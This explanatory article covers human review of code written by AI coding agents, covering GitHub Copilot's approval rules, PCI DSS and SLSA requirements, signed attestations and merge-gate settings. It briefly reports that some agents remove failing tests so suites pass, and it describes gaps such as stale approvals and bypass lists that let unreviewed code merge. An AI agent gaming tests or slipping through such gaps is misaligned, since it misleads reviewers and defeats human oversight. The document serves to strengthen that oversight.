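# Human review of code changes made by AI agents: independent reviewers, prompts and session logs, recorded approvals and merge gates

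## Agent-written changes and what a review has to show

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program, usually before the change takes effect. Software teams use it to catch mistakes, to spread knowledge of the code and to make it harder for one person to slip in something harmful. The practice developed when people wrote the changes. At some companies, AI systems now write most new code, and much of it comes from coding agents. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task by itself, reading files, running commands and saving its edits. The reviewer may be the only person who ever reads an agent's change, and an auditor, a customer or an accident investigator may later want proof that the reviewer read it.

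### One change from task to merge

In an invented but ordinary case, a developer at an online shop wants customer service staff to be able to refund part of an order. The shop keeps its code on GitHub, a code-hosting platform. She describes the task in a few sentences and gives it to Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's own coding agent. She is the requester, the person who gave the agent the task that produced the change. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a team can also set the agent to start on a schedule or whenever someone files a new issue. In those cases nobody asks the agent for the particular change, and the nearest thing to a requester is whoever set up the automation.

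The agent works in a temporary environment with access to the shop's repository, which holds the code and its history. It reads the task and any prompt files, which are stored instructions (often under a name such as AGENTS.md) on how the team builds and tests its software. Then it edits the code and runs the tests. A session log records the instructions the agent received, the files it read, the commands it ran, the output and its stated reasoning. While the agent works, the developer can follow the log and send further instructions, which is called steering, as GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes.

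The agent saves its edits as commits, which are labelled sets of changes, on a branch, a copy of the code kept separate from the main version. GitHub names Copilot as the author of these commits and the developer as co-author, and each commit message links to the session log. The commits then go into a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared code, which has a page for discussion and approval. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists the page's contents, including the conversation, the test results and the diff, which shows line by line what the change adds and removes.

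A colleague who reads and approves the diff is an independent reviewer if they did not request, write or steer the change. An AI reviewer, meaning an AI system that comments on, approves or blocks changes, may have looked at the pull request first.

The shop has also set up a merge gate, a rule that blocks a merge until the change meets set conditions, here one approval and passing tests. GitHub provides this through branch protection, which it explains in *About protected branches*. After the approval, someone merges the pull request and the refund code joins the main branch, from which the shop builds its live site. GitHub's entries on who approved what, and when, serve as the shop's system of record, meaning the records it treats as authoritative.

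The agent may add another commit between approval and merge. The approval is then stale, because the reviewer gave it to an earlier version. Some people, bots or access tokens may also have a bypass, which is permission to merge without meeting the gate's conditions.

### What changes when an agent writes the code

When a person writes a change by hand, they have gone through every line before the reviewer sees it. When an agent writes it, there may be no such person. The developer at the shop could try the new refund button once, see it work and ask for a review without opening the diff. Some open-source projects have written rules against this. LLVM, a large compiler project, lets contributors use any tool, but they must read all AI-generated code before asking anyone else to review it and should be able to answer questions about it. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* also makes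 the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code. It forbids agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the work. Projects largely have to trust contributors to follow such rules, since a commit looks the same whether or not the person requesting the review has read it.

Asking the author to explain a change is also harder when the author is an agent. A colleague who wrote a strange line two years ago can often explain it, or at least remember that there was a reason. Once an agent's run ends, a later run can only reconstruct the reason from the code and any surviving record. Often little survives. GitHub describes the decisions made in local sessions with an AI assistant as "untracked and lost to time unless committed". Communication can also fail during the review itself. GitHub's guide for reviewers,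 *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, warns of pull requests that get no response after a detailed comment, or where the agent answers but misses the point.

Scorecard, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), rates the security practices of software projects. It gives no credit for reviews by bots, including AI systems, because they provide no confidence that a second person understands the change if the originator becomes unavailable. When an agent writes a change and the requester does not read the code, no person understands the change until the human reviewer does.

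A quick look also reveals little, because agents tend to produce tidy code that can still contain serious errors. GitHub's guide warns that code can compile and pass every test but still be wrong, and that some agents remove failing tests so that the test suite passes. It cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that agent-written code had more redundancy and more technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder) per change than human-written code, yet reviewers felt better about approving it. If that finding holds up, feeling comfortable about approving a change is poor evidence that the review was adequate.

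The share of code written by AI has also risen. In *Cloud Next '26*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said that 75% of new code at Google was "AI-generated and approved by engineers" in April 2026. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives the company's earlier figures as 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share of merged code written by Claude, the company's AI model, at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

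Both figures are self-reported by companies that sell the models, and they measure different things. Pichai gives no method and does not say whether a line that a programmer accepted from an autocomplete tool counts as AI-generated, or whether the engineer who approved the code was the one who had asked for it. The second omission matters more here, since "approved by engineers" could describe an independent review or a requester accepting her own agent's work. Anthropic measures the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because its attribution has gaps and the remaining lines include automatically generated files that no human wrote either. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

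The high share of agent-written code is harder on reviewers because the total amount of code has also grown. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company cautions that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. They are still a fairly good measure of the review work, because somebody has to read every line, whatever it is worth. If colleagues read at their old pace, they must spend eight times as long on review or leave most of the code unread. Anthropic calls human code review "a new bottleneck".

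Reviewers outside the laboratories are under pressure too. Anthropic puts the number of commits on GitHub at roughly one billion in 2025 and at 275 million a week by mid-2026. GitHub's guide describes a developer who starts a dozen agent sessions before lunch, and its checklist for reviewing one pull request takes about ten minutes. If each session ends in a pull request, one developer creates two hours of reviewing for others in a morning. Unsurprisingly, human review has fallen where researchers have measured it, at one company and on public GitHub.

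### What "defensible" means

A review is defensible if an outsider can later confirm that, before the merge, a qualified person other than the requester examined the exact version being merged and had enough information to judge it.

The outsider might be an auditor checking compliance with the payment card industry's rule on review by someone other than the author, or an investigator working out how a faulty refund page cost the shop money. Such a person wasn't present and doesn't know the team, so they give little weight to assurances that "we always review" and depend on what the records establish.

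"Qualified" is the hardest part of the definition to verify. GitHub counts approvals from people with write permission, but that permission doesn't prove skill. A team can provide better evidence by requiring approval from a code owner, someone it has designated as responsible for that part of the code. An outsider still has to trust the designation or ask how the team made it.

The person who requested the change cannot be its independent reviewer, however skilled she is, because she knows what she meant and is likely to read the code with that meaning in mind. There is also a security reason: Scorecard's documentation treats a required second reviewer as protection against an attacker who has taken over a contributor's account. A colleague can point out a faulty line and remain independent, but he loses that independence if he starts telling the agent how to rebuild the feature, because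 he is then steering the work.

A defensible review can still miss a bug. According to Scorecard's documentation, reviewers may overlook flaws, collude with a malicious developer, or even be that developer using a second account. The definition ensures only that people who have no reason to believe the claim "someone qualified examined this" can check it.

### Four questions for every case

Each part of the definition turns into a question about how a team works:

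- Who reviewed? There has to be a qualified person other than the requester.
- What could the reviewer see? "Enough information to judge it" may mean more than the diff, for example the original task, the test results or the session log.
- How did the approval enter the record? The outsider needs a name, a time and the exact version.
- Could the merge have happened without it? If so, the review depended on habit, and habits lapse under pressure.

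The refund change shows why a team needs a good answer to all of them.

Suppose the developer who asked Copilot for the change also approves it. She has read the whole diff and the session log, and the platform has recorded her approval against the exact version and blocked the merge until she gave it. A platform that only checks whether the approver differs from the author named on the commits would accept her approval, because the commits name Copilot. But only one person took part, so if she has misunderstood the shop's refund rules, or someone has stolen her account, nobody else was in a position to notice. GitHub has closed this gap by not counting the requester's approval of a Copilot pull request towards the required number (*Review output from Copilot*). However, administrators can let the AI reviewer's approval count, though the setting is off by default (*Copilot code review can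 now approve pull requests*, 2026). A shop that turns it on and requires only one approval could then meet its own rule with no independent person involved.

This time the reviewer is an independent, competent colleague from the payments team, and the record and the gate are in good order. The developer ran the agent on her own computer. GitHub does not share such local sessions by default, whereas anyone with access to the repository can see the cloud agent's sessions. She also left the pull request description empty. Her instructions to the agent said that only managers may refund more than 200 euros, but the agent left out that check on one path through the code. The colleague sees a clean diff and passing tests. The diff shows which lines were added or removed, but without the developer's instructions he has no way of knowing that a check is missing.

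An approval record can mislead even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the colleague, with the full instructions in hand, studies the change and approves it on Monday. On Tuesday the agent adds a commit because the developer asked for a small addition. GitHub stores the state of the diff at the moment of approval and can dismiss the approval when the diff changes, but a team has to turn that setting on. If it is off, Monday's approval still satisfies the merge gate, and Tuesday's code goes live without review. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker can use the same gap to insert dangerous code just before the merge. An outsider who sees only a name and the word "approved" would have no reason to suspect this. An approval in a chat message is even weaker evidence, because it may not name a version. An attestation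 is a stronger record. It is a signed, machine-readable statement that an event such as a review took place for a given version of the code, so the outsider can compare that version with the one that went live.

Finally, even if the shop has capable reviewers, full information and careful records, a change can still be merged without review. Suppose refunds break on a Friday evening, and an administrator asks the agent for a fix and merges it at once. GitHub's branch protection does not apply to administrators by default, so the gate does not stop him. The record accurately shows no approval, but that does not help the customers whose refunds went wrong. Agents can also be given permission to bypass rules. GitHub's documentation suggests adding Copilot to a ruleset's bypass list where a rule, such as one that admits only certain commit authors, would otherwise block the agent. If the same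 ruleset also requires review, the exemption may cover that requirement too, even if no one intended it to.

This last question is particularly hard for outsiders to answer. Under GitHub's older branch protection rules, Scorecard needs an administrator's access token to check whether a project dismisses stale approvals and applies the rules to administrators. Without that token, it scores the project as if it met both requirements. Scorecard can read the newer repository rules without an administrator's token. But current settings don't show which settings applied on the day of the merge.

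## Two written standards: payment card security and SLSA

Two published standards, one for payment card security and one for the software supply chain (SLSA), contain rules on who must check a code change. The software supply chain is the set of steps and tools through which code reaches its users. Neither set of rules mentions coding agents, so a team has to work out how they apply to code written by an agent.

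### The payment card rule

Businesses that handle card payments have to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS. Version 4.0.1, from June 2024, was still the published version when the Council asked for comments on it in June and July 2026, according to its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026).

Requirement 6.2.3 covers software that a company writes for itself or pays another firm to write. WithPCI's *Bespoke and custom software is reviewed prior to being released into production* reproduces the text. The company must review such software before release to find and correct security weaknesses. The reviews must look for existing and emerging vulnerabilities and check that developers followed secure coding guidelines. People, automated tools or both may do the reviewing.

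Requirement 6.2.3.1 adds conditions for manual reviews, meaning reviews done by people. According to WithPCI's *If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, the reviewer cannot be the "originating code author" and must know code-review techniques and secure coding practices. Management must also review and approve the change before release. A person counts as management if the company has formally made them accountable for release control and they neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so a release manager without a senior title can qualify.

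These extra conditions apply only if the company reviews code manually. A company that relies entirely on automated review can meet 6.2.3 without any independent human reviewer, and read literally, the requirement allows an AI reviewer to do the entire review. The explanatory text under 6.2.3 mentions formal review and sign-off by management, but the requirement itself does not, so compliance with 6.2.3 alone doesn't prove that a person looked at the code.

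Both requirements set release as the deadline for review, which makes them weaker than a merge gate. The shop in the refund example could merge the agent's code on Monday, review it on Wednesday and release it on Thursday without breaking either rule. But PCI DSS also lets a company design its own controls if they achieve a stated objective, and the objective for manual review is that the process "cannot be bypassed and is effective at discovering security vulnerabilities". A company that takes this route would find it hard to meet that objective without some kind of gate.

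To check compliance, an assessor reads the company's written procedures, interviews staff and examines evidence of actual changes. The testing procedures do not prescribe a form for that evidence, so the assessor decides whether a ticket comment is enough.

### Who is the author of agent-written code?

The rule against reviewing one's own code depends on who counts as the author. For the refund change, that could be the agent that produced the code, the developer who requested it, or whoever is named on the commits.

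If the agent is the author, the developer may review the change herself, provided she has the required knowledge. Someone else still has to give management approval. But the standard's explanation describes this step as approval "that the code was reviewed", so a manager might only check that her review exists. The developer who requested the code would then be the only person who had read it.

If the developer is the author, a colleague has to review the code and a third person has to approve the release. A small team may struggle to find three people for every change.

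If the committer counts as the author, whether a developer may review her agent's code depends on how the team uses its tools. Copilot's commits name the developer only as co-author, and it is unclear whether a co-author counts as an author. An agent on the developer's own computer will usually commit under her name, because Git, the version control program, takes the name from her settings. She could therefore be allowed to review the code when Copilot commits it but not when the agent on her computer does. If a colleague commits the agent's work for her, she may review it and he may not, even though she steered the agent.

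| Who counts as the author | May the requester be the reviewer? | People needed, including the release manager |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Yes | Two |
| The requester | No | Three |
| The committer | Only if the commits carry another name | Two or three |

The literal argument for treating the agent as the author is that the developer wrote no code. The rule's wording gives some support to the opposite view, because "individuals other than" the author seems to imply that the author is also an individual, which software is not.

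The rule's purpose is a better guide. *PCI Requirement 6.3.2*, an explanation of the rule's predecessor by the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, gives "to allow for an objective review" as the reason for excluding the developer. A requester is unlikely to review the code objectively, because she reads it with her own intentions in mind and may want the task finished. The name on the commit doesn't change that. Treating the requester as the author therefore fits the purpose best, although an assessor could reasonably disagree.

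The standard's wording does not settle the matter, and organisations that copy it into their policies also copy the ambiguity. Stanford University IT's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews policy*, for example, uses the same phrase, "originating code author". The PCI Security Standards Council has said it is beginning the next iteration of the standard, which may help. *Preparing for PCI DSS v5.0*, from the compliance firm Tevora, reports that almost nothing is known about the new edition except an indication that it would address AI systems.

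A team can comply under all three readings without waiting for the answer if a knowledgeable colleague who did not request, steer or commit the change reviews it and a release manager approves it. The team should also write down whom it treats as the author of agent-written code, because assessors test a company against its own procedures.

### The four levels of the SLSA Source Track

SLSA stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. PCI DSS relies on an assessor who visits the company or examines its files, whereas SLSA is meant to let anyone with access to a piece of software check how its producer made it. SLSA's *Source* sets out the Source Track, which covers the history of the code up to the point where it enters a protected branch. It has four levels, and each one adds to the level below:

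- Level 1 requires the team to keep its code in a version control system, so that every version has a fixed identifier.
- Level 2 requires a complete history that nobody can rewrite. The platform must record each change to a branch, who made it and when. It must also issue source provenance, which consists of attestations about how each version came to exist.
- Level 3 requires the platform to enforce the organisation's own rules on chosen branches, for example that every change must pass the tests.
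- Level 4 requires two trusted persons to agree to every change on a protected branch before it goes in.

A team that only wants to show that its tests always ran can stop at level 3. For human review it needs level 4.

From level 2 upwards, the platform must create the provenance at the time of the update. Each rule that the organisation claims to enforce also has a starting version, and the claim holds only while enforcement is continuous. If the shop's administrator switches off required review, merges an urgent fix and switches the rule on again, the shop must restart its claim from a later version. Today's settings do not show what the settings were on the day of a merge, but an auditor can check the provenance for the merged version to see which rules the platform enforced at the time.

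Level 4 also requires approval to cover the final version of the change, so if the agent adds a commit during the review, the reviewers have to examine that commit too. Approval is valid only for a particular context, such as one branch of one repository. If the shop copies the approved refund code into a different product, the code needs a new review there. SLSA makes an exception for well-understood automatic merges, such as creating a branch for a release.

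The platform must clearly show reviewers the result of accepting the change, which for text means a diff. It does not have to show them the task, the agent's instructions or the session log. SLSA recommends, but does not require, that reviews cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code.

### Can a bot or an AI system be one of the two parties?

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an AI reviewer cannot be one. If the organisation lets an AI reviewer's approval count on GitHub, that approval may satisfy its own merge gate, but it does not count towards SLSA level 4.

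The pair can be either one trusted person who uploads the change and another who reviews it, or two trusted persons who both review it. If the developer runs an agent on her own computer and uploads the result under her name, she is the uploader, and a review by one colleague completes the pair. If Copilot uploads the commits itself, the uploader is not a person, so on a strict reading the change needs two human reviewers.

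The developer may be one of those two reviewers, since SLSA does not exclude people who requested a change, but she cannot be both. At least one trusted person besides her must therefore agree to the change, whoever counts as its author, so Level 4 avoids the difficulty over the word "author" in PCI DSS.

Under the strict reading, requiring a single approval may not be enough. If an independent colleague approves Copilot's change and the developer who requested it never reviews it, only one person has formally agreed. The shop could argue that her request counts as agreement, but she made it before the code existed. It is safer to have her record that she has read and accepts the final version, even though GitHub does not count her approval towards the required number.

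Even at level 4, SLSA lets an organisation give a "trusted robot" a permanent exception from rules, including two-party review. SLSA's examples are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to the outside libraries a program uses. A trusted robot may act only in explicitly defined contexts, and no single person must be able to influence its identity or code.

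A coding agent is a poor candidate for this exception. Dependabot makes one narrow kind of change, while a coding agent makes whatever change its requester describes. Copilot might pass the test on a literal reading, because no single employee of the shop can alter its program. But one employee can decide what it produces by writing the task or editing a prompt file. With an exception, that employee could put code on the main branch without a second person's review, which two-party review is meant to prevent. An outsider who reads a claim of level 4 should therefore ask which robots are exempt.

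### Signed attestations and weaker records

Both standards need evidence that the approval took place, and some kinds are much easier to dispute than others. The strongest kind in common use is a signed attestation that contains the commit hash.

A commit hash is a long number that Git computes from the files in a version, the commit message and the hashes of the commits before it. Changing a single character changes the hash, so the hash identifies one exact version. The platform signs an attestation by processing the statement with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key issued the statement and that nobody has altered it since.

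A chat message offers neither protection: it often names no version, and many chat systems let people edit or delete messages.

A ticket comment is somewhat better because it is stored with the task and shows a name and a time. But it usually refers to the pull request as a whole, and the agent can add commits after the comment is written. Including the commit hash in the comment would solve that problem, but an administrator of the ticket system may still be able to change the text.

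A line in a commit message, such as "Reviewed-by" followed by a name, is hard to alter later because the commit's hash covers it. But whoever creates the commit, including an agent, can type any name. The line also cannot contain the hash of its own commit, since that hash depends on the message. Adding the line after the review creates a new commit, with a new hash, that the reviewer never saw.

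The signature on an attestation proves where the statement came from, but the statement may still be false. If a thief has taken over the colleague's account, the platform will correctly sign a statement that this account approved the change. SLSA lists stronger protection against phishing and stolen access tokens only among its future considerations. The auditor also has to trust whoever holds the secret key. If the shop's administrators hold it, they could sign a statement about a review that never happened.

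SLSA also leaves much of the format open. It defines a summary attestation that gives the level a version has reached, but the permitted values for the source level end at level 3. The platform can add the organisation's own labels, such as one for two-party review, and the organisation decides what they mean. SLSA lists a "code review" attestation as an example of provenance but does not define its contents. Two companies' attestations about human review could therefore record quite different facts.

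Removing code from a repository's history can break the link between a record and the version it describes. If a court orders the shop to remove a file from its history, every later commit gets a new hash, and existing approvals point to commits that are no longer in the repository. SLSA permits such removals only for legal or privacy reasons and requires a documented process for them. A team that wants to keep its approvals linked to the code also needs a list matching old hashes to new ones.

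### The Linux kernel's sign-off and its AI label

The Linux kernel project relies heavily on typed lines in commits, including the "Signed-off-by" line, which agents may not add. This line gives the project a named person to hold responsible, but it is not evidence of independent review, because the person who submits agent-written code often requested it.

Other people add lines as a change moves towards the kernel. A proposal posted by Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* has a sign-off from its author, Christian Brauner, and another from Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and had shortened the description. It also names three reviewers, but the lines do not record which version each of them read. These lines are better evidence than they would be inside a private company because an outsider can look up the discussion on the public mailing list, but checking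 them takes investigation.

The Linux kernel project also tried disclosing AI use with an "Assisted-by" line, which originally named the agent and the model version. In July 2026, Brauner proposed replacing those details with "LLM", short for large language model, because model names gave companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information. When Corbet posted the proposal, he mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the lines before accepting changes. Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, replied that it was easy to teach an agent to write its own disclosure, with notes on how people had used it, such as for design or tests.

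In October 2026 the kernel's senior developers agreed to drop the line. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle included the line, or about 10%. Nobody knows the share of changes that were AI-assisted, but one maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors now use AI tools. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*, many contributors did not know about the requirement and others deliberately left the line out. The removal was still a proposal when Linuxiac reported on it, but the kernel's published guidance no longer contains the section on attribution.

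So many people failed to label agent-written code that maintainers could infer almost nothing from a missing label. Any team that plans to rely on people to label such code could have the same problem. A platform that records the agent's identity automatically does not depend on the contributor's honesty or memory, at least for agents that run on the platform.

The Linux kernel project expects contributors to explain how they used their tools. Its *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tells them to include the prompts if one prompt or a few short ones produced most of the code, and to summarize longer sessions. Contributors must also understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they cannot, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review.

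Neither PCI DSS nor SLSA requires this of the person who requested the code. The kernel project cannot enforce it automatically, but a maintainer can ask the contributor to explain the change in more detail. The contributor answers on a public mailing list, and that answer is much better evidence of understanding than a sign-off. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that the project has also started to run AI reviewers on proposed changes. LinuxStans notes that a human still has to sign off.

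### A sample approval record

SLSA's example of a summary attestation contains the commit hash, the repository, the verifier, the time, the policy and the result. It has no fields for the reviewer or the requester, both of which are needed to check that the review was independent. The record below adds them, along with a reference to the session log. It shows what the shop's platform could sign when the colleague from the payments team approves the refund change. All the values are invented.

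| Field | Sample value | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Repository and branch | shop/payments, main | Whether the approval was for the place where the code ended up |
| Commit hash | 4f1c9e7ab2d05836c1e49f70a8d3b6259e0c7f14 | Whether the colleague approved the exact version that the shop merged |
| Reviewer | M. Okafor, account 2207 | Whether he was a code owner for payments on that day, and what training he had |
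| Requester | L. Brandt, account 1984 | Whether the requester and the reviewer are different people |
| Policy version | Review policy 3.2 | Which rules applied at the time, including who counted as qualified |
| Log reference | Session 7731, with a hash of the log file | What the agent received and did, and whether anyone has altered the log since |
| Time of approval | 12 October 2026, 14:06:31 UTC | Whether the approval came before the merge and the release |
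| Issuer and signature | The code-hosting platform's key | Whether the platform issued the record and nobody has changed it |

Merging can create a new commit whose hash differs from the approved one. If the platform joins the two branches with a merge commit, the approved commit stays in the history, where the auditor can find it. Many teams instead "squash" a pull request, which combines all its commits into a single new one, so the approved hash appears nowhere on the main branch. SLSA allows extra fingerprints for such cases, including one that covers only the files, not the message or history. That fingerprint will match if nobody else has changed the main branch in the meantime. Otherwise the platform has to record which approved commit led to which merged one.

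Account numbers are more useful than names because two employees can share a name. One employee can also have two accounts, so the auditor may still need the company's staff records to confirm that accounts 2207 and 1984 belong to different people. Naming the requester also helps with PCI DSS, because the commit already shows the committer, and with both names an assessor can apply any of the three readings of "author". The release manager's approval needs a separate record.

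The policy version matters because rules change. If the shop starts requiring two reviewers for payment code in November, an auditor who looks at October's changes the following year should not mark them as violations. But the number 3.2 is useless if the shop has overwritten the document, so the reference has to lead to a stored copy of the old policy.

The log reference lets the auditor see what the agent did, as long as the shop has kept the log. It does not show whether the reviewer opened the log. The time should come from the platform's clock, because anyone who creates a Git commit can set its date.

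### Did the reviewer read the change?

Neither PCI DSS nor SLSA requires proof, for each change, that the reviewer read or understood the code. A reviewer could click "approve" without opening the diff, and every field in the record could still be correct.

PCI DSS comes closer, because it requires reviewers to know review techniques and secure coding, while SLSA requires only that the organisation has authorised them. A PCI assessor also interviews staff and could ask the colleague to explain a change he approved, but the interview would cover a few changes at most, perhaps months after their approval. According to WithPCI, the guidance printed with requirement 6.2.3.1 acknowledges that reviewing is tiring and advises companies to keep each review small, monitor reviewers' workload and assign them applications they know. A company could monitor workload by tracking how many lines each reviewer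 approves per day. An implausibly high number would be a good reason to doubt the reviews, but a moderate one would not prove that anyone had read the code.

The time of approval gives a similar hint. If the colleague approves 2,000 lines 30 seconds after the agent finishes them, he has not read them, but a two-hour delay doesn't show that he has, since he may have been doing something else. Specific questions and comments on the pull request are better evidence because they are difficult to write without looking at the code, though neither standard requires them.

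In the refund example, even if the colleague read every line of the diff, he could overlook the missing manager check because he never saw the developer's instructions. The shop would then release the faulty code while meeting both the manual review rule of PCI DSS and the two-party rule of SLSA, provided that the colleague knows secure coding, the developer also accepts the final version, and a release manager approves it.

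## GitHub's rule against approving your own agent's work

PCI DSS does not specify who counts as the author of agent-written code, but a code-hosting platform needs a rule because it must allow or refuse each merge. When a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked Copilot, its coding agent, for the change. GitHub says that another reviewer must approve the change before anyone can merge it.

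The rule has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals. GitHub says that a human must review and merge the cloud agent's draft pull requests, and the agent cannot mark its own work as ready for review, approve it or merge it. But that human can be the person who requested the change, and they can merge it after only a glance.

### The wording since 2025

GitHub announced the agent in May 2025 with the rule already in place. The company wrote that the developer who asks for a pull request "cannot be the one to approve it", so that a team's existing review requirements would still hold. In July 2025, GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* also said that users could not approve a pull request they had started by assigning an issue to Copilot.

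By late July GitHub had softened the wording. In GitHub's *Revisión de una solicitud de incorporación de cambios creada por Copilot*, a partly translated help page on an unofficial mirror site, requesters can approve the pull request, but their approval does not count towards the required number. By May 2026 GitHub had extended the rule from people who assign an issue to anyone who asks Copilot to create a pull request, including in a chat window. The shorter September 2026 version reads "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count".

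GitHub's pages are inconsistent about whether the requester can submit an approval. In June 2026 its page on the agent's risks still said that GitHub prevents the requester from approving, and Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, a training page from GitHub's parent company, says the same. If GitHub instead accepts the approval without counting it toward the merge requirement, the approval will still appear on the pull request, and an auditor who counts by hand will count one too many. A team aiming for SLSA level 4 may still want that approval on record as the requester's formal agreement.

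The requester is still supposed to read the code. In its advice to large companies, GitHub calls the person who triggered the agent the first-line reviewer and says the approver shares responsibility for the merged result. GitHub has also begun to treat the requester as an author in searches. Since June 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026), a search for one person's pull requests also returns those Copilot opened at that person's direction. An auditor can therefore find both kinds with a single search, though the results mix them.

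Teams can also assign tasks on GitHub to agents from other companies, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. GitHub states its approval rule only for Copilot, so a team that uses another agent should test whether the requester's approval counts before relying on the merge gate.

### The parts of the merge gate

A team builds its merge gate from a ruleset, a set of rules for chosen branches. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes these rules, most of which are optional.

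The team first requires a pull request for every change. A pull request alone doesn't need anyone's approval, so the team also sets a required number of approvals. A reviewer who finds a problem can choose "Request changes", and the merge must then wait until that reviewer approves. If the reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the objection. Taken literally, "anyone" includes the requester. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) announced a setting in July that limits dismissal to chosen users, teams or apps.

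The team can require a code owner's approval for specialist code, although one approval is enough when a file has several owners. For particular files, it can also name up to 15 teams and require up to ten approvals from each. For example, an online shop could require two approvals from the payments team for changes to the refunds folder and one approval from anybody for changes to the help pages.

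If the team turns on dismissal of stale approvals, GitHub removes an approval when the diff changes. A new commit can change the diff, and so can updating the branch with other people's work. Since 2023, an approval can also become stale when the merge base changes (GitHub, *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests*, 2023). The merge base is the most recent version that the branch and the main code have in common, and GitHub calculates the diff from it. If the merge base changes, the diff that would be merged may differ from the one the reviewer approved.

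Teams that find it tiresome to collect every approval again after each small fix can keep older approvals valid and require only that someone other than the person who made the latest push approve it. GitHub calls this a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers. It recommends dismissing stale approvals if the team worries that somebody might add unapproved code to an approved pull request.

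Required checks are automated tests and scans that must pass before a branch can merge. Any person or program with write permission can set the result of any check, so a developer could mark a failed test run as passed unless the team specifies which app the result must come from. By default, the branch must also be up to date with the main code. In a busy repository, this can take up reviewers' time because each update may change the diff and remove their approvals.

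The last part is the bypass list, which can include people with certain roles, teams and apps. In November 2025, GitHub began letting teams add Copilot coding agent to the list (*Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets*, 2025). At the time, Copilot could not sign its commits, and GitHub automatically disabled it in repositories whose rules it could not meet. By June 2026, GitHub said the agent's commits were signed. A team that exempted Copilot because it could not sign commits no longer needs the exemption, but it remains until someone removes it. GitHub now advises companies to put agents' pull requests through the same checks and rules as everyone else's.

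### The gate as a condition

The purpose of all these settings fits into one condition. Let h be the hash of the current commit and A(h) the set of people who approved that exact version. R is the set of people who asked the agent for any part of the change, C is the set of people who committed any part of it, and n is the required number of approvals, which is at least one. The platform should allow the merge only if

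|A(h) − (R ∪ C)| ≥ n, every required check has passed for h, and nobody used a bypass.

In words, take everyone who approved the current version, remove anyone who requested or committed part of it, and count who is left.

GitHub's gate is looser than this condition in several respects. For example, it compares diffs, whereas the condition uses the commit hash. Rewording a commit message changes the hash but not the diff, so the approval survives, but its record now refers to a commit that the team did not merge.

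GitHub also lets some people who committed to a branch count as its reviewers. Its optional rule on the latest push applies only to the last person to push. If a reviewer adds 50 lines to Copilot's branch by hand and Copilot then pushes something else, the reviewer can approve the change, including those 50 lines. Administrators can also let approvals from Copilot's AI reviewer count toward the required number, so that number may be met with fewer human reviewers.

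### Priya, Sam and 480 lines

Priya, a developer, assigns Copilot an issue that asks for a way to export customers' orders to a spreadsheet. Copilot opens a pull request with 480 changed lines. The repository requires one approval and passing tests, and it dismisses stale approvals. Her colleague Sam has not been involved in the task.

| Event | Current commit | Approvals that count | Can anyone merge? |
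|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot finishes and the tests pass | a41f | 0 | No |
| Priya reads the change and approves it | a41f | 0 | No |
| Sam reads the change and approves it | a41f | 1 | Yes |
| Priya asks for a clearer error message and Copilot pushes 12 more lines | c7d2 | 0 | No |
| The tests pass again and Sam approves the new version | c7d2 | 1 | Yes |

After Sam's first approval, A(a41f) contains Priya and Sam, R contains only Priya, and C is empty because Copilot is not a person. That leaves Sam, so the count is one. When Copilot pushes again, the current commit becomes c7d2, which nobody has approved yet, so the count returns to zero.

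Sam can read just the 12 new lines and check how they fit with the 480 he already knows, which might take a few minutes.

### When Sam tells the agent what to fix

Suppose Sam prompted the second push. While reading the export code, he decided the spreadsheet was too long and asked @copilot in a comment to leave out orders older than a year. Copilot made the change on the same branch and, as GitHub describes, asked Sam to review it.

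Sam steered the agent, so he is no longer an independent reviewer of those lines and may not notice that the accounts department needs orders from three years ago. In the condition above, he now belongs to R as well, so his approval should not count.

GitHub has enough information to apply that stricter rule. According to GitHub, Copilot's co-author line also covers people who request a change to an existing pull request, so Sam's name should be on the new commit. But it is unclear whether GitHub uses this to discount his approval. In the help page from late July 2025, GitHub wrote that if someone other than the original requester asked for Copilot's latest change, that person's approval "can count". This applied to repositories that require approval of the latest push, where the final push needed n + 1 approvals. With n = 1, Priya's team would have needed two approvals, neither from Priya.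 Even if one came from Sam, the other had to come from a third person, who would normally be independent.

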